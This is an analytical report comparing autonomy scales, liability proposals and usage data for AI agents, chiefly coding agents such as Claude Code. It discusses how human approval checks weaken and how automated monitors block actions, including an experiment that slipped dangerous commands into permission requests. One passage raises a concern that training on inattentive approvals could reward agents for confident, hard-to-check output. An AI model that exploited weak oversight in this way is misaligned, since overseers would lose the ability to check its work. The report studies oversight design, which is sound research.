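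Unlike Feng's, Mitchell's definition concerns what an agent is able to do, which Feng and his co-authors would mostly call agency. Feng's imaginary research agent can run code at all five levels, including L1, where the user directs the work. Under Mitchell's definition, its status depends on what limits the developers put on that code. A ban would therefore need to specify clearly which limits count, because almost every agent on sale has some.

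Feng and colleagues agree that the risks of L5 agents may outweigh the benefits in most cases, but they describe two possible exceptions. If a task is too complicated for the user to understand, her interventions could make the result worse. And if the agent works in a sealed simulation, its mistakes may not affect anyone outside. The first exception is weaker, because a user who can't understand the task will also struggle to tell when to switch the agent off. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel are stricter and would allow full autonomy only if the agent is wholly contained, reliably aligned with what people want, and limited in its abilities.

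A harder problem for Mitchell's position is that semi-autonomous agents are safer only if people use the control they have. Her later work with Ghosh and Passi describes users who stop paying attention after repeated approval requests. Keeping an approval step therefore isn't enough to get the benefits she expects from semi-autonomy, though this doesn't make full autonomy any safer. Her case is strongest for agents that can take irreversible actions in the outside world, where even an inattentive supervisor might prevent some disasters.

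### Liability by level

*An Autonomy-Based Classification* (Soder, Smakman and colleagues, 2025) proposes using an AI agent's autonomy to help decide who should pay when the agent causes harm. The proposal is modelled on Britain's law on automated vehicles, which moves responsibility from the driver to the company once a car is driving itself. The paper was written for the European think tank Interface, with the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body.

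Soder and her co-authors propose a way to assign liability for AI agents under tort law, which lets people claim compensation for harm without having a contract with whoever caused it. Usually the victim has to show that someone failed to take reasonable care. This can be difficult with an AI agent, because several companies may have contributed to it and none may have foreseen what it would do. The proposal therefore sorts agents into five levels, and users would bear less of the liability as their control decreased. Companies that built the model, the surrounding software or the tools would often be jointly liable, so the victim wouldn't have to work out which one made the mistake.

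At level 5, the law might go further and impose strict liability, meaning a developer would have to pay even if it had been careful. Level 4 agents might be exempt if they had enough built-in checks, such as approval for payments. Soder and her co-authors hope this difference would encourage developers to build agents that people can control.

In their summary, responsibility starts to move from users to developers at level 3, but a later passage leaves it mainly with users up to that level. Their levels also combine who controls the agent with how general it is and what it can access. Feng's calculator agent would be hard to place because it runs unsupervised but can do almost nothing.

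The hiring assistant poses a more serious difficulty because the company can switch it from review to direct mode in a menu. If less control always meant less liability, the company could reduce its liability by telling the recruiter to stop checking. Soder and colleagues recognise this danger, which economists call moral hazard, and answer that users should still have a duty to choose and deploy agents carefully. That would keep the company responsible for choosing direct mode, which seems right, but it also means the level alone can't determine who is liable.

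Developers could exploit the scheme in the opposite direction. A vendor might add an approval button to get its agent into a lower level, knowing that busy customers will press it without reading. The law would then make the recruiter a moral crumple zone, liable for mistakes they had little real control over. Soder and her co-authors want developers to plan for failures of human oversight, and the scheme would work only if courts enforced that duty strictly.

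Even then, the rejected applicant might get no compensation, because changing who is liable doesn't help if the law doesn't recognise the loss. Soder and her co-authors give lost earnings from a missed job as an example of "pure economic loss", for which damages are often hard to recover under tort law.

*Regulating the Agency of LLM-based Agents* (2025) proposes measuring and adjusting agency through patterns in the model's internal activity. It breaks agency down into how rigid an agent's preferences are, how independently it operates and how persistently it pursues goals. Regulators could then limit agency in particular fields, set an overall ceiling, or have insurers charge more for agents that score higher. Such a measurement would be harder to manipulate by adding an approval button. Insurers would also need to know the agent's permissions, such as access to a company's bank account,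 because the measurement wouldn't cover them.

No regulator appears to have adopted a general scale of autonomy for AI agents. In April 2025, Soder and colleagues noted that agents had no authorisation system comparable to Britain's for cars. The closest legal examples still apply to single activities, such as driving in Britain or renewing prescriptions in Utah. ExxonMobil's levels apply only to its own systems.

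## How much autonomy users give a coding agent

The scales for AI agents mostly rate what an agent's design or settings allow it to do alone. How much it does alone in practice depends on the people who use it. Most of the evidence about these users concerns coding agents, because programmers were the first to use agents in large numbers. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) drew on millions of interactions with the company's models. Much of it is about Claude Code, an agent that reads a programmer's files, edits code and runs commands. At the time, Claude Code asked permission before editing files or running commands unless the user had changed the settings.

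### What Anthropic measured

Anthropic used two sources of data. The first was Claude Code sessions, which it could follow from start to finish but which were overwhelmingly about software. The second was a random sample of 998,481 tool calls (single actions, such as running a program or sending a message) by agents that customers had built on its models. The sample covered more kinds of work, but Anthropic couldn't link the calls into sessions, so it had to judge each one separately.

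One measure of Claude Code's autonomy was the length of a turn, the time from when the agent starts working until it finishes, asks a question or is interrupted. The median turn lasted about 45 seconds and hardly changed, but the 99.9th percentile, the length that only one turn in 1,000 exceeds, rose from under 25 minutes in late September 2025 to over 45 minutes in early January 2026. It then fell slightly as the number of users doubled.

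The rise was smooth, with no jumps when new models came out. Anthropic concludes that it came partly from better models and partly from users learning to trust the agent and giving it more ambitious jobs. It also thinks existing models could handle more autonomy than people give them. That may be true, but turn length is weak evidence for it, because a faster model shortens the turn for the same work and a slow computer lengthens it, even if the user supervises just as closely.

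Users also changed how they supervised the agent as they gained experience. People with fewer than 50 sessions let Claude Code run with full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, the figure was over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted it more often, in about 9% of turns, compared with about 5% for people with around ten sessions.

Some of this difference may come from who becomes a heavy user rather than from how users change with experience. The figures on automatic approval cover users who signed up after 19 September 2025, so anyone who had reached 750 sessions by the time of the study had averaged about five a day. People who used the agent that often may have been more willing to trust it from the start. The default settings also matter, because they required new users to approve each action by hand.

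About 80% of the sampled tool calls came from agents that appeared to have some safeguard, such as restricted permissions, and 73% appeared to have a human in the loop in some way. Only 0.8%, or about 8,000, appeared irreversible. Anthropic gives emailing a customer as an example of an irreversible action, so the hiring assistant's rejection letters would presumably count.

These totals are less reliable than the timings because Claude classified the data and privacy rules kept the researchers from inspecting it. When they checked Claude's work on other data, it sometimes found human involvement where there was none, so they treat its estimates as upper limits. But the estimates could also miss some involvement, since a customer might review an agent's work later, where Claude couldn't see it. "In the loop in some way" is also a much looser standard than Baum and Laux's test, which is whether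 the action would have waited for a person.

### One product at several levels

*The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) rated 30 widely used agents on the scale of five user roles, from operator (L1) to observer (L5). Many of the agents received a range of levels. Claude Code, for example, was rated L1 to L4. In plan mode it is most like a simple chatbot, while with automatic approval it can take many steps without asking. The user can switch between these modes in the middle of a job.

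A label for the whole product would therefore give little information about any particular session. SAE avoids this problem with cars by classifying features instead of vehicles, and the same approach would work for an agent's modes. An employer could then classify its own installation, since administrators can set the default mode for all staff.

The mode alone doesn't determine how much the agent does without the user. Anthropic says autonomy in practice also depends on the model, the user and the product's design. The model affects it by stopping to ask questions, which Claude Code did more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. It most often stopped to offer a choice between approaches, and only 11% of its stops were to get approval before acting.

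How much autonomy users give a coding agent may depend more on their habits than on the kind of work. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed 203 developers and found that autonomy varied much more between developers than between activities. The survey first used the five user roles to ask about autonomy, but people in the pilot found them difficult and slow to interpret. The researchers replaced them with a five-point scale running from close supervision to independent work. The pilot was a small test, but it suggests that two people may not choose the same role, which the scheme relies on them to do.

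A single level also hides how users and agents divide the decisions. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) used Claude to analyse about 400,000 Claude Code sessions from October 2025 to April 2026. On average, users made about 70% of the planning decisions, such as what to build, but only 20% of the decisions about how to carry out the plan. On the five-role scale, the same session could look like collaboration during planning and something close to observation afterwards.

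The more users knew about the task, the more the agent did for each instruction. A novice's prompt typically set off about five actions and an expert's about 12. Novices' sessions ended in success, with evidence such as passing tests, 15% of the time, compared with 28% to 33% for users at the intermediate level or above. These comparisons adjust for differences in the type and value of the work. But Claude judged both the user's expertise and the session's success from the same transcript, so a session that went smoothly may have made its user look more expert.

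The finding suggests that people can retain control even when an agent has high autonomy. An expert who gives precise instructions and knows what to check can let an agent take 12 steps and still have more influence on the result than a novice who approves five steps without understanding them.

### How people answer permission requests

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (2026) reported that users accepted 93% of Claude Code's permission requests. By August, Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) put the figure at 97%. But users rejected 39% of the plans that the agent presented for approval.

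Many users had also stopped permission requests from appearing. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks switched off. Nearly half of active command-line users had written a standing rule that let some commands run without a request, and most of those rules were broad enough to allow almost anything.

A 97% approval rate could mean that nearly all the requests were harmless, so it doesn't prove that people are careless. Anthropic therefore ran an experiment with 1,053 paid testers. Partway through a coding session, it replaced the text of one permission request with an obviously dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session, but only about 5% after 50 or more requests. An automated check blocked 89% of the same commands.

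The testers were working in a test environment, so they had less reason to be careful than a programmer whose own files were at risk. Anthropic also had a commercial interest in showing that it could do without the requests. But the decline during a session is harder to attribute to low stakes, since the testers had equally little at stake at the beginning.

On 14 August 2026, the company made the automated check the default for new Claude Code sessions on its individual and team plans, unless the user or an administrator had chosen otherwise. The check allows or blocks each action, and after repeated blocks the agent goes back to asking for approval. A programmer who had never changed the settings therefore went from being in the loop for each command to being on the loop. The February figures on automatic approval predate this change, so they aren't evidence of how closely people supervise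 the agent now.

### Active monitoring or fading attention

Anthropic interprets its February figures as a change in how users supervise the agent as they gain experience. New users check each action in advance and rarely need to interrupt. Experienced users let the agent work and step in when something goes wrong, which the company takes as a sign of active monitoring. It advises governments against requiring approval for every action, because this would slow people down without necessarily making anyone safer. It recommends that rules focus instead on whether people can monitor the agent and intervene.

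Mitchell and colleagues are much less optimistic, arguing that "oversight degrades the overseer". Someone using an agent has to pursue her own goal while judging its plans, tools and results, which arrive faster than she can read them, so she relies on shortcuts. Over time she gets less practice at the work itself, and so becomes worse at noticing mistakes. Bainbridge made a similar argument about plant operators in 1983.

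Coding agents pose a danger that plant operators didn't face. Developers often use people's approval to train or evaluate their models. If tired users approve whatever sounds confident and is easy to skim, training may reward agents for producing it, which would make later output even harder to check.

The interruption rate is the main evidence for Anthropic's reading, but it has other explanations. Anthropic acknowledges that experienced users may take on harder tasks that need more input. Longer turns also give users more actions to interrupt. If new users' turns contained five actions and experienced users' turns 12, as with the novices and experts in the expertise study, interruptions would fall from one per 100 actions to one per 133. This is only an illustration, because experience with Claude Code isn't the same as expertise in a task, but it shows that people can interrupt a larger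 share of turns while interrupting less often per action.

People most often interrupted the agent to supply missing technical information or corrections (32%). The next most common reason was that the agent was slow, stuck or excessive (17%). This is evidence that users pay attention to whether the job is going well, but not that they would notice a command that leaks a password.

Wu's survey suggests that reviewing an agent's code and reviewing its actions are separate skills or habits. Among developers who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code, 61% still often approved at least one type of action without looking closely. Wu and colleagues point out that reading a secret file or running a command may leave no trace in the finished code. Developers who knew of security incidents or risky practices approved actions without close review more often than those who didn't. The sample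 wasn't representative, and developers described their own behaviour, but the survey didn't depend on data from a company that sells agents.

Mitchell and her co-authors present no new data. They rely partly on research on older forms of automation, a study of doctors who use AI during colonoscopies, and early evidence of reduced brain connectivity in people who write essays with a language model. None of this shows that programmers get worse at supervising agents over months of use. Anthropic's experiment with paid testers is better evidence of fading attention than most of what they cite, but it covers only single sessions, so it can't show a lasting loss of skill.

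Another of their sources supports both sides. For *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 experienced developers, 12 of whom worked at Microsoft, as the researchers did. The developers set limits before the agent started, planned the work with it, watched it run and reviewed the results. This oversight involves much more than clicking "approve", and much of it happens before anything can go wrong. But the developers also found the agent's code hard to review, and some took passing tests as a guarantee that it was correct.

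The two sides agree that a stream of permission requests gives little protection, but Anthropic has moved the routine checking to software, while Mitchell and colleagues want to help people check better. They suggest having users record their own view before seeing the agent's, planting known errors to see who catches them, and scheduling breaks and regular work without AI. They concede that users may dislike such measures and that employers could use the monitoring data to judge staff performance.

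Anthropic seems right that users don't need to approve every action, at least for code. Its claim that experienced users monitor the agent effectively is much less certain. None of these studies tested it directly by planting dangerous actions in sessions with automatic approval and counting how many the users stopped in time.

Supervising an agent would be harder in hiring than in coding. A programmer can run the code and undo most changes, but a recruiter can't test whether a rejected candidate would have been good at the job. Anthropic warns that supervision may develop differently in fields where checking a result takes as much expertise as producing it.

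### What developers disclose

Anthropic has published figures on how people use its agent, but the 2025 AI Agent Index suggests that disclosure about safety is patchy across the industry. Staufer and colleagues recorded 45 pieces of information about each of 30 agents as of 31 December 2025, using public documents and correspondence with developers. Eight of the 45 concerned safety, testing and social impact. The researchers found no public information for 135 of the resulting 240 entries (56%).

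| Finding | Agents out of 30 |
|---|---|
| No published results from the developer's own safety tests | 25 |
| No information about testing by outsiders | 23 |
| No documented practice of disclosing by default that the agent is an AI | 21 |
| A documented way to pause or stop the agent | 20 |
| A safety report on the agent itself, not only the underlying model | 4 |

Developers may have done tests even where information about them is missing. The researchers didn't test the agents themselves, and only four of the 30 developers gave substantive comments when invited to correct their entries. The figures are also a year old. But a buyer can't rely on an unpublished test, and a report on the underlying model doesn't cover the tools and permissions that turn it into an agent.

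More autonomy didn't come with more public safety information. Perplexity's Comet, an agent that operates a web browser, was rated L4 to L5, the highest in the index. Users couldn't easily intervene during a task. Staufer and colleagues found no safety evaluation of Comet as an agent and no outside testing. Claude Code was the only product with public information in all eight safety entries.

Agents for businesses had the largest share of missing safety information, at 66%. They also tend to change autonomy level between setup and use. In HubSpot's Breeze, for example, a customer configures the agent step by step, and its actions need approval by default. Once deployed, an agent triggered by a record change can work in the background without approval, which the index rates as L5. HubSpot can't foresee every way customers will use the agent, and customers can't inspect the OpenAI model inside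 it. Staufer and colleagues warn that dividing responsibilities like this may make it unclear who is responsible when something goes wrong.
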